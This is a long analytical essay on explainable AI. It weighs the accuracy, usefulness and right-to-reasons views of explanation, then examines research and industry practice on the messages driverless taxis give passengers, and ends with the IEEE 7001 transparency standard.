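Predictions were clearly worse at 70% and 55% than at 100%. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. The average was 6.6 points lower at 85%, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 14.8 points lower to 1.7 points higher, so the true effect could be zero or quite serious. There was no meaningful further drop between 70% and 55%. Baer and colleagues take this pattern to suggest a threshold somewhere between 100% and 70%. But the 70% group was already within five points of guessing, which left little room for a further drop at 55%.

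The result for the fully correct heatmaps matters most for the four-premise argument. The 51 people in that group fell into two clusters, one that did well and one that stayed near chance. Twenty-three got at least 16 of the 20 test lines right, and the other 28 didn't, even though their explanations were just as accurate. Even among the 23 who did well, only 12 could say what the pattern was, while nine named a wrong one and two reported none. People's sense of their own understanding was also unreliable. In the same group, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, but so did 40% and 37% in the two groups that did barely better than guessing.

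It is less clear which premise failed. The heatmap showed people where to look, but they had to infer from the feedback that a peak meant A and a valley meant B. A sentence stating the rule would probably have helped many of them more than any improvement to the heatmap. If so, part of the problem was that the explanation wasn't sufficient for its recipients, rather than that they couldn't take it in. For others, the format may have been the obstacle. Across the four groups, 23 people who tried to describe the pattern mentioned only the highlighting, not the line underneath.

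The earlier experiments that Baer and colleagues review mostly compared correct explanations with plainly wrong ones. Morrison and colleagues found that wrong explanations made people worse at identifying birds, especially people who weren't experts. Spitzer and colleagues found the same with architectural styles, and people still did worse when they later worked alone. Cabitza and colleagues reported a similar pattern with logic puzzles. All three studies measured how well people and the AI did together, so the wrong explanations may have changed how much people relied on the AI rather than what they understood about it.

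Other researchers tested whether existing explanation methods with better accuracy scores helped people more. Colin and colleagues had people study saliency maps and then predict a model's outputs. They found no clear link between the maps' accuracy scores and how well people predicted, and on some datasets people did worse with the more accurate maps. Nguyen and colleagues found no relationship between such scores and how well people and AI systems classified images together. People often succeeded even when the map highlighted the wrong place, presumably because they could recognise what was in the picture. When Kares and colleagues compared three methods, which one came out best depended on whether they used people's ratings, tests of their understanding or computed scores.

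These studies are weak evidence that accuracy doesn't matter. The methods' maps also differed in appearance and complexity, and the differences in accuracy were often small. Baer and colleagues removed those confounds and found that accuracy had a clear effect when the heatmap was far off target and people had no other information to rely on. Nobody has yet shown that the smaller differences in accuracy that developers compete over affect users.

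The synthetic task has its own limits. Every group got an explanation, so the study can't show whether a heatmap that is 55% correct is worse than none. All the errors were sideways shifts, whereas a real method may scatter its errors or make the same one every time. The simulated AI was always right, so a correct explanation described both the AI and the task. If a real model relies on the wrong cue, an accurate explanation of the model could still mislead someone about the task. The participants were graduates who spent about 12 minutes online. Engineers who work with heatmaps for months might learn to read them much better.

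### When an inaccurate explanation helps

An explanation's accuracy may neither guarantee its usefulness nor be needed for it. Sarkar says in *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?* that models can be useful even when both the model and its explanation are incorrect.

Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people judged whether hotel reviews were fake. Compared with seeing only the AI's prediction, seeing heatmaps from the LIME method as well raised people's accuracy by 10 percentage points. Heatmaps that highlighted words at random raised it by 7 points, with a confidence interval from 3 to 10. The intervals for the two gains overlap considerably, so most of the benefit may not have come from showing what the model relied on. Perhaps any highlighting makes people read more carefully. The random heatmaps helped people judge the reviews, but they would not have helped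 an engineer find out why the model called a review fake.

The result also bears on Fok and Weld's claim that an explanation helps only if people can use it to verify the answer. Guo and colleagues think this is too narrow. A doctor can't use a notice that a system is often wrong to verify any particular answer, but the notice could lead her to give more weight to what she knows about the patient.

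Teachers and scientists use some false statements deliberately. The ideal gas law treats the molecules of a gas as if they didn't interact, though in every real gas they do. London's Tube map shows winding tunnels as straight lines. Philosophers call such distortions *idealizations*. *SIDEs* (Sullivan, 2024) asks why some of them work and others don't. At low pressure and high temperature, interactions between molecules hardly affect the relation between pressure, volume and temperature, so the gas law distorts only what makes little difference. A simplification in a Dutch public health institute's model of nitrogen pollution did cause a significant error. To save computing time, the model assumed that nitrogen from roads spread only 5 kilometres, but let nitrogen from farms spread much further. It therefore attributed too much of the pollution to farms, and the institute later dropped the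 simplification.

An explanation of an automated system can likewise be false but useful in some situations and dangerous in others. Suppose an instructor tells firefighters that a driverless taxi will stop for anyone who stands in front of it. If the taxi brakes at 6 metres per second squared, it needs about 0.6 metres to stop from 10 km/h and about 23 metres from 60 km/h, not counting the distance it travels before the software reacts. At an accident scene where traffic is crawling, the rule's inaccuracy doesn't matter, and the rule is much easier to remember than a table of braking distances, but relying on it on a fast road could get someone killed.

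Sullivan proposes testing whether an explanation's distortions are harmless by removing the features it treats as irrelevant and checking that the decision stays the same. The sufficiency tests for language models closely resemble this test. By such standards, Sullivan finds that popular methods, including LIME, SHAP and counterfactual explanations, often fail as idealizations.

The main objection to useful simplifications is that their audience may not know where they fail. Physicists know where the gas law breaks down, but a passenger who hears "Stopping for an object on the road" can't tell whether the software registered an unidentified obstacle, which the announcement simplifies harmlessly, or the computer crashed and the cabin system played a default message. Even defenders of approximate explanations accept that this is a problem. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) says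 that approximations keep their value if people remain aware of where they depart from the truth. The survey *Explaining Explanations* (2018) goes further and calls it "fundamentally unethical" to present a simplified description to increase trust if users can't understand its limitations.

This objection doesn't rule out simplification, because people can understand a limit without understanding the model. It would be enough to tell the firefighters, "This applies only at walking pace." But someone has to find the limit and state it honestly, and the recipient usually can't check whether anyone has. The Dutch farmers at least had a published figure of 5 kilometres that people could dispute.

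### Whether accuracy or understanding comes first

Some researchers would settle the matter by putting accuracy first. Sullivan quotes Rudin's view that explanations of black boxes "must be wrong". The reasoning is that if a readable explanation matched the black box in every case, people could use it instead of the black box. An explanation that is simpler than the model must therefore differ from it somewhere, and the recipient doesn't know where. Rudin recommends using readable models from the start in high-stakes cases.

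Much of this side's case depends on Jacovi and Goldberg's distinction between accuracy and plausibility. Jin and colleagues argue in *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* that people normally assume an explanation is accurate when they judge whether it makes sense. Sun adds that inaccurate explanations can hide how a model fails.

In *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, Fleisher (2022) calls this the rationalization objection and tries to answer it. He accepts that a method like LIME computes something different from the black box and sometimes gives different outputs. But he argues that these differences don't rule out substantial understanding, because good scientific models also differ from what they represent. One of his examples is a model that explains why vampire bats share blood with bats that failed to feed. It assumes that bats reproduce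 asexually and that there are infinitely many of them, but it still shows why a habit of returning favours could spread.

Fleisher's reply shows that an inaccurate explanation can still provide understanding, but not that any particular LIME explanation does. Biologists can check whether the pattern is real by watching bats, whereas an applicant who receives one explanation of one refusal has nothing to compare it with.

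Other writers put the recipient's understanding first. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), the goodness criteria and the grasp-ability test* (2018) contrasts two kinds of theory. Non-pragmatic theories count a correct answer as an explanation whether or not the person who asked can follow it, while pragmatic theories, such as van Fraassen's, also require the answer to be a good one for that person. The paper favours pragmatic theories for AI because an explanation that users can't understand seems pointless, but it grants that "good for the audience" could easily become a matter of taste.

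In *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Páez (2020) argues that nobody can give a true causal explanation of a black box's decision, because the decision emerges from millions of interdependent values. He concludes that researchers should stop requiring explanations to be true and aim for understanding, which people can get from models, maps and examples that aren't strictly accurate. Zerilli, in *Explaining machine learning decisions*, likewise thinks it broadly right to prioritise intelligibility over completeness, and even over realism.

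Páez overstates how hard it is to give a true explanation, because an explanation can leave out nearly everything and still be right about what it includes. For example, researchers found that a language model almost stopped making an error when they renamed two parameters. They had identified a cause of the error without tracing the whole calculation.

Two examples that Páez discusses show the disagreement most clearly. The philosopher Duncan Pritchard imagines someone who believes that vandals burned down his house, when the cause was faulty wiring. Pritchard concludes that this person doesn't understand why his house burned down, and that understanding why something happened therefore requires the truth. Páez answers with an engineer who uses Newton's physics to find out why a bridge collapsed. Newton's theory is strictly false, but it would be odd to say that the engineer can't understand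 the collapse.

Both verdicts seem right, because the errors are of different kinds. Newton's theory is slightly wrong about the forces on a bridge, but correcting it wouldn't change which part failed. The story about vandals gets the cause wrong. A lender's letter that rounds the debt figure is like the engineer's report, while one that attributes to debt a refusal caused by the applicant's postcode is like the story about vandals. Most of the writers on both sides could probably accept this distinction. Fleisher says that if a lender tells an applicant that her income was too low, that had better be what drove the decision. Páez himself wants simplified models to be as faithful to the original as possible, with their limits fully disclosed.

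A conflict remains when no explanation is both right about the main cause and simple enough to follow. A refusal might depend on hundreds of inputs, each with a small effect that varies with the others. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), a study of systems that detect fake reviews, describes a choice between faithful accounts that nobody can use and user-friendly stories only loosely connected to what the model did. The lender could avoid both by writing that no single factor decided the case, which would be true and easy to understand but of little help to the applicant. A loose story does little harm when the model recommends films. But Rudin would say that the lender shouldn't have used such a model, and for loans that seems the better answer, provided a readable model predicts about as well.

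### Whether proven reliability can replace explanations

Another response is to stop requiring explanations when a system has a good enough record, as the philosopher Alex John London argues for medicine. Doctors have long used treatments without knowing why they work, because trials showed that patients did better with them. If a hospital rejects an accurate black box for a less accurate system it can explain, some patients will go undiagnosed. *The Allure of Simplicity* (2023) describes this as an argument from consistency, since it holds AI systems to the same standards of evidence as other medical interventions.

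Maya Krishnan extends the point to discrimination. People often want explanations to catch unfair treatment, but auditors can find it by comparing outcomes between groups, and developers can correct it without understanding how the model works internally. Such a comparison would be more informative than any explanation of the model for the regulator who couldn't tell what "years at current address" stood for.

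Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma hold that a reliable system must fit what experts know about the subject as well as score highly on tests, a view they call computational reliabilism. A program that scored people's criminality from photographs of their faces would not count as reliable even if it did well on a test, because experts have no reason to think that faces indicate criminality. *Beyond Transparency* (Durán, 2026) develops this position further.

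Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, objects that what matters is the final decision, which a person usually makes in high-stakes settings. He cites a study by Schemmer and colleagues in which people judged hotel reviews alone and then with advice from a system that was right 86% of the time. Their accuracy fell from 55.5% to 53.9% because they kept their own answer in 72% of disagreements. Dell'Acqua found the opposite problem among 181 professional recruiters who each assessed 44 job candidates. Recruiters with an 85% accurate system did worse than those with a 75% accurate one. The better system seems to have made them careless, since they spent less time and clicked less.

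These are good reasons not to infer the quality of decisions from a system's accuracy, but weaker reasons to require explanations. Buijsman admits that when researchers added feature attributions or counterfactual explanations, people's reliance and performance improved little or not at all. He suggests that these methods fail to produce understanding, and points to a few studies in which explanations designed to make checking easier did reduce over-reliance. A defender of reliability could accept all of this and measure how reliable the person and the system are together. If they did better without an explanation, the case for leaving it out would be as strong as London thinks.

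People also learn little about individual mistakes from a system's good record. If a system decides 10,000 applications and gets 98% right, it gets 200 wrong, and each of those 200 people knows only that the system is usually right. Some of them could find the error by looking at the data in their files, as the van buyer could, without an explanation of the model. Others will have correct files but object to how the system weighed the facts, and as Buijsman points out, they can't argue against reasoning nobody has told them about.

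### Reasons as a matter of fair procedure

Suppose a housing agency's system correctly refuses a woman's application. She has no right of appeal, and she is moving abroad next week and will never apply again, so an explanation would not help her. Does the agency still owe her one?

Several philosophers whom Buijsman discusses would be inclined to say yes. Denise Meyerson and Catriona Mackenzie hold that defendants should have the chance to be heard even when the court would reach the right result without hearing them. Seth Lazar argues that AI systems give some people power over others, and that those who hold such power must justify it even if they use it well. Kate Vredenburgh bases a right to explanation on informed self-advocacy, the ability to pursue one's goals within a system of rules and to hold people accountable for mistakes. Her view gives the woman a weaker claim than Lazar's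 does, because it depends more on what people can do with the reasons they receive.

On this view, an explanation must be true but doesn't have to be useful. Few people would accept a court that convicted the right person and refused to say why, even if the prisoner could do nothing with the answer. If the agency gave the woman a false reason or a sentence with no content, it would still owe her an explanation, even if the false reason satisfied her completely. Fleisher adds that she must also be in a position to understand the explanation.

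If agencies and banks owe people true and understandable reasons, and current methods can't reliably extract them from a black box, it seems nobody should use black boxes for important decisions. Buijsman thinks institutions can avoid this conclusion by giving the system a different job. In one hospital project, an AI system suggests which tests would reduce the uncertainty about whether a patient has sepsis. Doctors then make the diagnosis from the test results and can explain it without mentioning the system. At a health insurer that Zerilli and colleagues describe, a system pays the claims it scores highly and sends the rest to employees, who decide without its help, so anyone whose claim is rejected can get reasons from the person who rejected it.

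The employee's reasons may not be accurate either, as experiments on choice blindness suggest. But a claimant can question the employee, who can look at the claim again.

His other example fits less well. In a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, one radiologist and one AI system examined each set of images independently, and if either found something suspicious, the woman was recalled for further tests. Buijsman argues, correctly, that the final diagnosis doesn't depend on the system, but the recall can. When only the system flags a woman's images, the radiologist has seen nothing wrong, so there may be nobody who can tell her why she has to come back. She would probably go anyway, because the follow-up tests can show whether she has cancer, which no explanation of the system's output could.

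## What explanations do for passengers in automated vehicles

A passenger in a driverless taxi can't steer or brake, so an explanation won't help her drive better, but it could still be useful. It can reassure her when she is frightened for no good reason, for example because the taxi braked for a cyclist she couldn't see behind a parked van. It can also make her worry when she has good reason to, help her decide whether to end the ride early, and help her report a fault that the company hasn't noticed.

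False reassurance can do harm, so people's feelings alone don't show whether an announcement was useful. Some passengers could also use an explanation to change how the car drives. *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* describes a taxi whose passengers can ask for a fast ride, a comfortable ride or a stop. A passenger who heard that the taxi was overtaking because it was in fast mode could ask for a comfortable ride instead.

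A driver who must be ready to take over can do much more with an explanation than a passenger can, but has far less time to hear it. Saying "Braking because a pedestrian is crossing the road" aloud takes about three seconds, and a car at 50 km/h travels about 42 metres in that time. The driver therefore needs to hear the warning before the reason, while a passenger loses little by hearing the reason after the car has stopped.

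Researchers can measure whether a message helps a driver. *What Did My Car Say?* (Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues, 2024) summarises a 2015 simulator experiment in which Koo and colleagues gave drivers "how" messages about what the car was doing, "why" messages about its reasons, or both. People drove more safely with both but preferred the "why" messages alone. *Effects of Explanation Specificity on Passengers in Autonomous Driving* (Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2023) describes a study by Kunze and colleagues in which a display at the edge of the driver's vision showed how uncertain the automation was. The drivers' workload fell, and they took over control better. Passengers don't take over control, so most studies of them measure feelings.

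### Vague and specific announcements

Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2024), in *A Transparency Paradox?*, tested whether passengers prefer announcements that reveal a car's mistakes or announcements too vague to reveal them. In a driving simulator with a virtual-reality headset, 39 people each took three rides of about four minutes through the same simulated town. The order of the rides varied. A voice announced what was ahead and why the car was stopping, moving off or changing lane.

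On one ride, the voice called every traffic light a "traffic sign", every pedestrian a "road user" and everything else that moved a "vehicle". On the other two rides it used specific terms, with an error rate of about 5% on one and 50% on the other. The car obeyed the traffic rules and hit nothing on all three rides. The simulated car made no perception errors. The researchers wrote the errors into the announcements, which stand in for those of a car that misperceives its surroundings but still drives well.

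During each ride, people could press a button whenever they felt confused, anxious or unsafe, but they couldn't take control. After each ride, they rated on seven-point scales how safe and how anxious they had felt, and how much they had wanted to take over.

| | Vague | Specific, 5% errors | Specific, 50% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | "Stopping because of the traffic sign on my lane" | "Van ahead on my lane" (it was a car) | "Stopping because cyclist is crossing my lane" (it was a pedestrian) |
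| Wrong announcements | None | 1 of 22 | 12 of 24 |
| Perceived safety | 4.89 | 4.93 | 3.86 |
| Anxiety | 2.81 | 2.79 | 3.93 |
| Wish to take over | 2.79 | 3.31 | 3.87 |
| Button presses | 2.26 | 1.64 | 4.90 |

The clearest result was for anxiety, which was significantly higher with 50% errors than with 5% errors (p = 0.01) or with vague announcements (p = 0.003). Button presses followed the same pattern.

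Perceived safety differed significantly across the three rides (p = 0.017), but neither specific ride differed significantly from the vague one. Omeiza and colleagues call the drop from 4.93 to 3.86 between the two specific rides significant without giving a p-value. The average ranks they report imply a value of about 0.03 after correction for multiple comparisons, so the drop probably is significant. They also write in their abstract that vague explanations "led to lower feelings of safety", but the data don't support this, since the vague ride scored only 0.04 points below the ride with 5% errors.

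The study reports one significant difference in passengers' wish to take over, between the vague ride and the ride with 50% errors (p = 0.017). This difference is borderline, because the reported ranks give p = 0.017 before correction and about 0.05 after it. The researchers may therefore have left out the correction here.

The 2023 paper covers only the vague ride and the ride with 5% errors. It found no significant difference in safety or anxiety, but people had a stronger desire to take over when the announcements were specific (p = 0.037). Omeiza and colleagues suggest that people who understood the car's reasons could compare them with how they would have driven themselves. The paper looks like an early report of the same experiment rather than independent support for it, because its means for both rides are identical to the later ones and it gives average ranks above 2, which are impossible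 with only two rides.

Neither paper includes a ride without announcements. The researchers left it out because earlier studies had found that explanations, even placebic ones, have positive effects. The experiment therefore can't show whether any of the three kinds of announcement was better than silence. Only two of the 39 people had ever been in an automated vehicle, and regular riders might react differently.

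### Wrong explanations of good driving

Kaufman and colleagues ran a larger experiment that separated two kinds of mistake. The 232 participants, all in the United States, watched 10- to 30-second videos of a simulated automated car. Each person saw nine situations, such as a pedestrian stepping into the road, three times each, with a different explanation each time. The driving in a given situation was identical all three times, and the analysis includes only situations in which the researchers judged it faultless. The explanations appeared on the dashboard, and a voice read them aloud.

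| Explanation | Example | Comfort relying on the car (0 to 10) | Would rely on the car rather than take control | Satisfaction with the explanation (0 to 10) | Confidence in its driving (0 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road" | 4.59 | 36.5% | 6.38 | 5.16 |
| Wrong reason | "Braking, a cyclist is crossing the road" | 3.48 | 24.3% | 3.13 | 3.68 |
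| Wrong action and wrong reason | "Merging right, a cyclist is crossing the road" | 2.71 | 16.0% | 2.20 | 2.84 |

All the differences between the three kinds of explanation were significant (p < 0.001). Even with correct explanations, most people would rather have taken control.

The viewers' loss of confidence in the driving seems fairly reasonable, though it surprised Kaufman and colleagues because the driving hadn't changed. If a car brakes for a pedestrian but announces a cyclist, its perception may be unreliable, and one good stop doesn't show that the next will be good. It is worse if the car announces "merging right" while braking, because either the voice has little connection to the driving software or the car isn't doing what the software planned. Only the second is dangerous, but a passenger can't tell which is happening.

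People also seemed to consider what would have happened if the car had done what it announced. Their confidence was about 0.45 points lower when the announced action would have caused an accident than when it would have been harmless.

The design probably made the mistakes easy to notice, because every viewer saw the same event with contradictory explanations. A passenger reading her phone might miss most of them. The viewers were also young, averaging 23.6 years old, and in no danger.

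### Whether worry counts against an explanation

Omeiza and colleagues call their result a "transparency paradox" because passengers like specific explanations but become anxious when these reveal many errors. The anxiety is a problem only if it is unjustified. In a real taxi that misidentified half of what it announced, passengers would be right to worry. The errors in the experiment were harmless only because the researchers designed the rides that way, which the passengers could not have known.

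The best argument for not telling passengers about the car's mistakes is that they may be able to do little about them. One participant wanted to look at the buildings but kept watching the road to check that the car was making the right decisions. Worry spoiled the ride, and watching achieved nothing because the participant had no controls. If a mistake makes no difference to the driving, the company can report it to its engineers instead, but someone there then has to act on it. And if passengers have a button for ending the ride, worry can be useful because it may lead them to press it.

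A fairly good system would also make mistakes that passengers notice. If each announcement has a 5% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, about two in three rides with 22 announcements would contain at least one mistake. In the experiment, though, people felt about as safe and calm with one wrong announcement in 22 as they did with vague ones. A company whose system is that good therefore has little reason to hide its errors, but a company whose system is wrong half the time has a strong reason to hide them from the passengers who most need to know.

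Vague announcements can be honest. "Vehicle ahead" is true of a van, may be all that a passenger wants to hear, and is the more accurate choice when the software can't tell a van from a car. But one participant said that general words made it seem as if the car had "a better understanding of the surroundings", because the announcements were always correct. A company that used vague words to hide frequent errors would encourage that false belief, even though every announcement was true.

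Waymo's passenger screen originally drew nearby vehicles from the points where the car's laser beams had hit them, according to *Trusting Driverless Cars*, a Google Design interview with Waymo's design lead from the first months of its paid service. The beams reach only the sides that face the car, so the vehicles on the screen looked half-finished, almost like an error. Waymo worried that riders would doubt the technology and replaced the points with plain blue rectangles.

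This change was probably honest, because the raw points, though accurate, would have led many riders to think that the car had seen only half a vehicle. The rectangles could still mislead riders if they looked just as solid when the object's identity was uncertain. Omeiza and colleagues recommend telling passengers how confident the system is and what its limits are. A short message such as "Stopping for something in the road, not yet identified" would do this.

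### Format and timing

People may not be helped most by the explanation format they like best. In *Towards Reconciling Usability and Usefulness of Explainable AI Methodologies*, Tambwekar and Gombolay (2023) asked 231 people online to predict what a simulated car on a three-lane motorway would do next. Everyone watched four short clips and made predictions, then repeated the task with an explanation of the car's general rules. Each explanation gave the same rules, either as a decision tree (a branching diagram of yes-or-no questions), a basic text, a more readable text or program code.

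People predicted significantly better with the tree than with either text, by more than one extra correct prediction out of four in the researchers' statistical model. Yet they rated the readable text as significantly more useful than the tree. People who knew little about computer science gained relatively more from the readable text. Some of those who got the code found it discouraging, and one said it made them "second guess" an initial choice.

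This was a test of forward simulation, which matters more to a safety driver in training than to a passenger. Few passengers need to predict a lane change, and even fewer would study a diagram during a ride. But as in the video-game experiment, people's ratings were a poor guide to which format worked.

Trust has the same weakness as a measure. *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxis* (Deng and He, 2026) cites a virtual-reality study by Brandt and colleagues that gave passengers information as text, text with sound, or text with sound and a human avatar. Trust rose as the presentation became richer, but an avatar doesn't make the car safer or the information more accurate. The paper also cites Gu and colleagues, who found that detailed text explanations helped keep passengers' sense of safety stable during incidents.

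There is less evidence about timing. In the 2024 simulator study, seven of the 39 participants complained about the timing of the vague announcements, but only one did on each ride with specific announcements. One participant wanted to hear the reason a few metres before the car stopped. The researchers had adjusted the timing on all three rides, so the vague wording may have been part of the problem. A passenger who hears "Traffic sign" still has to work out whether the light is red, and the car has stopped by the time they do.

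Deng and He interviewed 18 people aged 19 to 29 who had used robotaxis in China, mostly Baidu's Apollo Go service, and took 22 rides themselves. Most of the riders wanted explanations when something unusual happened, such as hard braking, a breakdown or a long stop. One also wanted to hear about routine lane changes. Several wanted to know more than the cause. One said the car should report an accident ahead and then offer a different route, and another wanted to know how many minutes the wait would last. The study didn't test whether such messages would help, but the riders' requests fit the earlier argument that passengers often need facts about what happens next.

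### What robotaxi services tell riders

The messages that riders described to Deng and He often fell short of this. One rider's taxi met another robotaxi at a turn, and neither moved for what the rider thought was ten or twenty minutes. The screen kept showing that there was a car ahead, and the rider guessed that the other taxi was showing the same message. The message was true and presumably gave the reason the taxi had stopped, but it didn't tell the rider whether the other car would move or whether anyone was coming to help.

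Another rider said the system sometimes described the traffic as "a bit complex", always in the same words, which is close to a placebic explanation. A third saw "sensor lost" on the dashboard and didn't know what it meant. The message was specific and may have been accurate, but the rider couldn't tell whether to ignore it or get out.

One of the researchers panicked and wanted to get out when her taxi began to drive very slowly, but she couldn't see an emergency button. Eventually she found a phone icon on the screen, and a remote safety driver stopped the car. Nobody explained what had gone wrong, then or later. The researchers also found conflicting instructions for opening the door. According to a safety video, passengers should press an emergency button, but according to a sign on the door, they should pull the handle twice. In an emergency, a mistake in those instructions could matter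 far more than a mistake in an explanation of why the car had stopped. Eighteen interviews and 22 rides can't show how common such problems are.

Waymo's passenger screen has shown reasons for the car's actions from the start. Google Design describes messages that explain why the car has stopped or that it is waiting for pedestrians to clear before a turn. Waymo uses sound sparingly, such as when the car brakes suddenly for something the passenger can't see. This makes sense for reassurance, because passengers don't need to be told about a red light they can see.

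Waymo also gives riders instructions. A May 2024 version of its help page says that the car may pull over or, if necessary, stop in the road, and that riders should then stay inside, keep their seat belts fastened and contact the support team. Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), sent to a California regulator, adds that riders can use an on-screen prompt to say they need urgent support. By then, the service was providing more than 450,000 trips a week.

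Google's *Waymo is bringing Gemini into its custom Ojai vehicles* (2026) announced in August that passengers in Waymo's newest vehicles could use the Gemini assistant to adjust the air conditioning or ask about a monument they were passing. The assistant is separate from the driving system. According to Waymo's *Say hi to new Ojai in-car experience* (2026), riders can use it to request a pullover, but it has no access to real-time driving data. It therefore has no reliable basis for telling a passenger why the car has just braked.

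The researcher Jane Manchun Wong found instructions for an unreleased version of Waymo's Gemini assistant in the code of the company's app and posted about them in December 2025 (Dataconomy, 2025). According to Wong's *Waymo Is Working on a Gemini AI Assistant. Here's the System Prompt*, the instructions forbid the assistant to explain, confirm or deny anything the car does on the road. If a nervous rider says "That seems close", the assistant should acknowledge the feeling and then say that the car sees all around it and is designed to keep a safe distance.

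The ban on explaining is sensible for an assistant without driving data, because any reason it gave would be a guess. The reassurance is harder to defend. The assistant would give it after a near miss as well as after a harmless pass, so it would also calm riders who had good reason to worry. The released version may have different instructions, and at least one seems to have changed. The earlier assistant was supposed to tell riders that it couldn't stop the car and direct them to a button on the screen. Riders can now request a stop through the assistant, so it could give the nervous passenger a more useful answer by saying that it can't see what the car is doing but can ask the car to pull over.

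## What technical standards for transparency require

A company that wants to send riders better messages than "sensor lost" might look for a technical standard, which is a document from an expert body on how to make, test or describe something. Standards are usually voluntary, though laws and contracts can make them binding. Some only give guidance, while others set requirements that an assessor can check.

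*IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) cites a survey of 84 sets of ethical guidelines for AI, of which 73 included transparency, more than any other principle. But the guidelines define transparency vaguely and in different ways, so nobody could use them to test whether a system is transparent. Winfield and colleagues describe a draft of what was, as far as they knew, the first standard on transparency. The IEEE, a professional association of engineers, approved the standard in December 2021 and published it in March 2022 as IEEE 7001-2021 (IEEE, 2022).

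The OECD's *IEEE Standard for Transparency of Autonomous Systems*, an entry in a catalogue of AI tools, describes the published standard's scope. The standard covers vehicles with automated driving systems, chatbots and medical software, and it keeps the draft's main idea of testable levels. Some details may have changed. For example, the draft left the highest level for users undefined, but IEEE's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* describes five levels for every group.

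### How IEEE 7001 defines transparency

The draft defines transparency as the transfer of information from a system or its designers to a stakeholder, someone with an interest in the system. The information must be honest and "relevant to the causes of some action, decision or behavior", and its form and level of detail must be meaningful to the stakeholder.

*Honest* corresponds to accuracy. Winfield and colleagues explain that information complies only if it is neither false nor deceptive. This is stricter than accuracy in that it also rules out true statements that mislead, such as a crash report that leaves out the worst part of the crash. But the draft's definition doesn't specify what the information must be true of. "Stopping for a cyclist" correctly reported an entry in the taxi's software but misdescribed the woman in the road. The company could avoid the problem by announcing that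 the taxi had *detected* a cyclist, which would be true of the software without claiming that a cyclist was there.

The condition *relevant to the causes* comes closest to sufficiency but is much weaker, because a single relevant fact satisfies it. The message "Clearance below one metre" was relevant to why the taxi had stopped behind the lorry, but it left out the measured clearance, which the remote operator needed. The condition also limits transparency to causes, and the passengers stranded in Wuhan needed other information more.

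The phrase *meaningful to the stakeholder* is the closest the definition comes to requiring usefulness. "Sensor lost" would probably fail this condition, because the rider who saw it didn't know what it meant. The message about a car ahead would pass, although it didn't help the rider whose taxi was stuck facing another robotaxi.

The draft also defines explainability as the extent to which a system's internal state and decision-making are accessible to non-experts. Explainability is therefore a part of transparency, and an investigator's data log can be transparent without being explainable.

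### Five groups and their levels

The draft names five groups of stakeholders. Users and the general public, which includes bystanders, are the two non-expert groups. The other three are safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses.

The list doesn't include engineers because, under the draft, designers, developers and operators apply the standard and are not its intended beneficiaries. The van buyer is harder to place because there is no separate group for people about whom a system makes decisions, even though loan recommendation systems are within the draft's scope. An assessor might count her as a user because she applied online, but the bank employee who reads the score is also a user and needs different information.

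Each group has its own scale from 0 (no transparency) to 5. Winfield and colleagues give shortened versions of two of the scales, as they apply to robots.

| Level | Users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | A manual that sets out how the robot will behave in different circumstances | A device that records the surroundings before and during an accident |
| 2 | The manual as an interactive visualisation or simulation | A time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and the robot's movements |
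| 3 | A "why did you just do that?" function | The same log in an open or industry-standard format, with high-level decisions added |
| 4 | A "what would you do if…?" function | The reasons for those decisions as well |
| 5 | Not defined | Tools that help investigators visualise the log |

Only the "why" function explains a particular decision to a user. The manual, the simulation and the "what if" function help people predict what the robot will do, the ability that tests of forward simulation measure. In one of the draft's examples, a care robot can answer "What would you do if I fell down?"

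The levels for investigators are cumulative, so a robot at level 4 must also meet levels 1 to 3. A company can offer users a "why" function without providing a manual, because the levels for users aren't cumulative.

For the general public, level 1 requires a system to identify itself as autonomous, and higher levels add warnings and information about the data it records. Certifiers need, at a minimum, documents showing how the maker tested the system. At higher levels they may need the source code and everything else required to repeat the tests, including details of the training data. The lawyers' scale concerns the company more than the system. It starts with certified quality management and adds an ethical risk assessment, ethical governance and complete audit trails.

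The drafters set level 1 at what a well-designed system of the time already had or could easily add, and made the higher levels harder to meet. In 2021 the "why" and "what if" functions were beyond the state of the art in robotics. With a language model, it is now easy to build a system that answers "why?", but much harder to make sure the answer is accurate.

### Assessing a robotaxi

Winfield and colleagues illustrate an assessment with RoboTED, an invented robot teddy bear that talks, recognises faces and crawls. The same method also applies to the taxi that stopped for steam. Suppose the taxi was standing in its lane when a motorcyclist swerved round it and hit an oncoming car, and investigators and lawyers now have questions too.

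| Group | What the company provides | Level | After the stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | A help page on how the taxi behaves, and a "Why did you stop?" button | 1 and 3 | The passenger hears "Stopping for an object on the road", but not whether to stay seated |
| General public | A greeting and door signs saying that the taxi drives itself, visible sensors, and a web page on what they record | 2 | The delivery driver behind doesn't learn why it stopped or whom to call |
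| Safety certifiers | A safety certificate, with descriptions of the system and of how the company validated it | 2 | The certifier can see how the company tested the taxi but can't repeat the tests |
| Accident investigators | An industry-standard log of sensor data, passenger commands, steering and braking, and decisions such as "stop in lane" | 3 | The investigator can see the steam and the decision to stop, but not what connected them |
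| Lawyers and expert witnesses | Certified quality management and an ethical risk assessment | 2 | The lawyer can see how the company handles risk in general |

RoboTED reaches levels 1 and 2 for users, level 1 for the public and level 2 for everyone else. The taxi does at least as well for every group, but it probably needs to do much better than a toy because it can kill people. The draft leaves the choice of levels to an ethical risk assessment and sets no minimum for vehicles, though safety-critical systems are generally expected to need higher levels.

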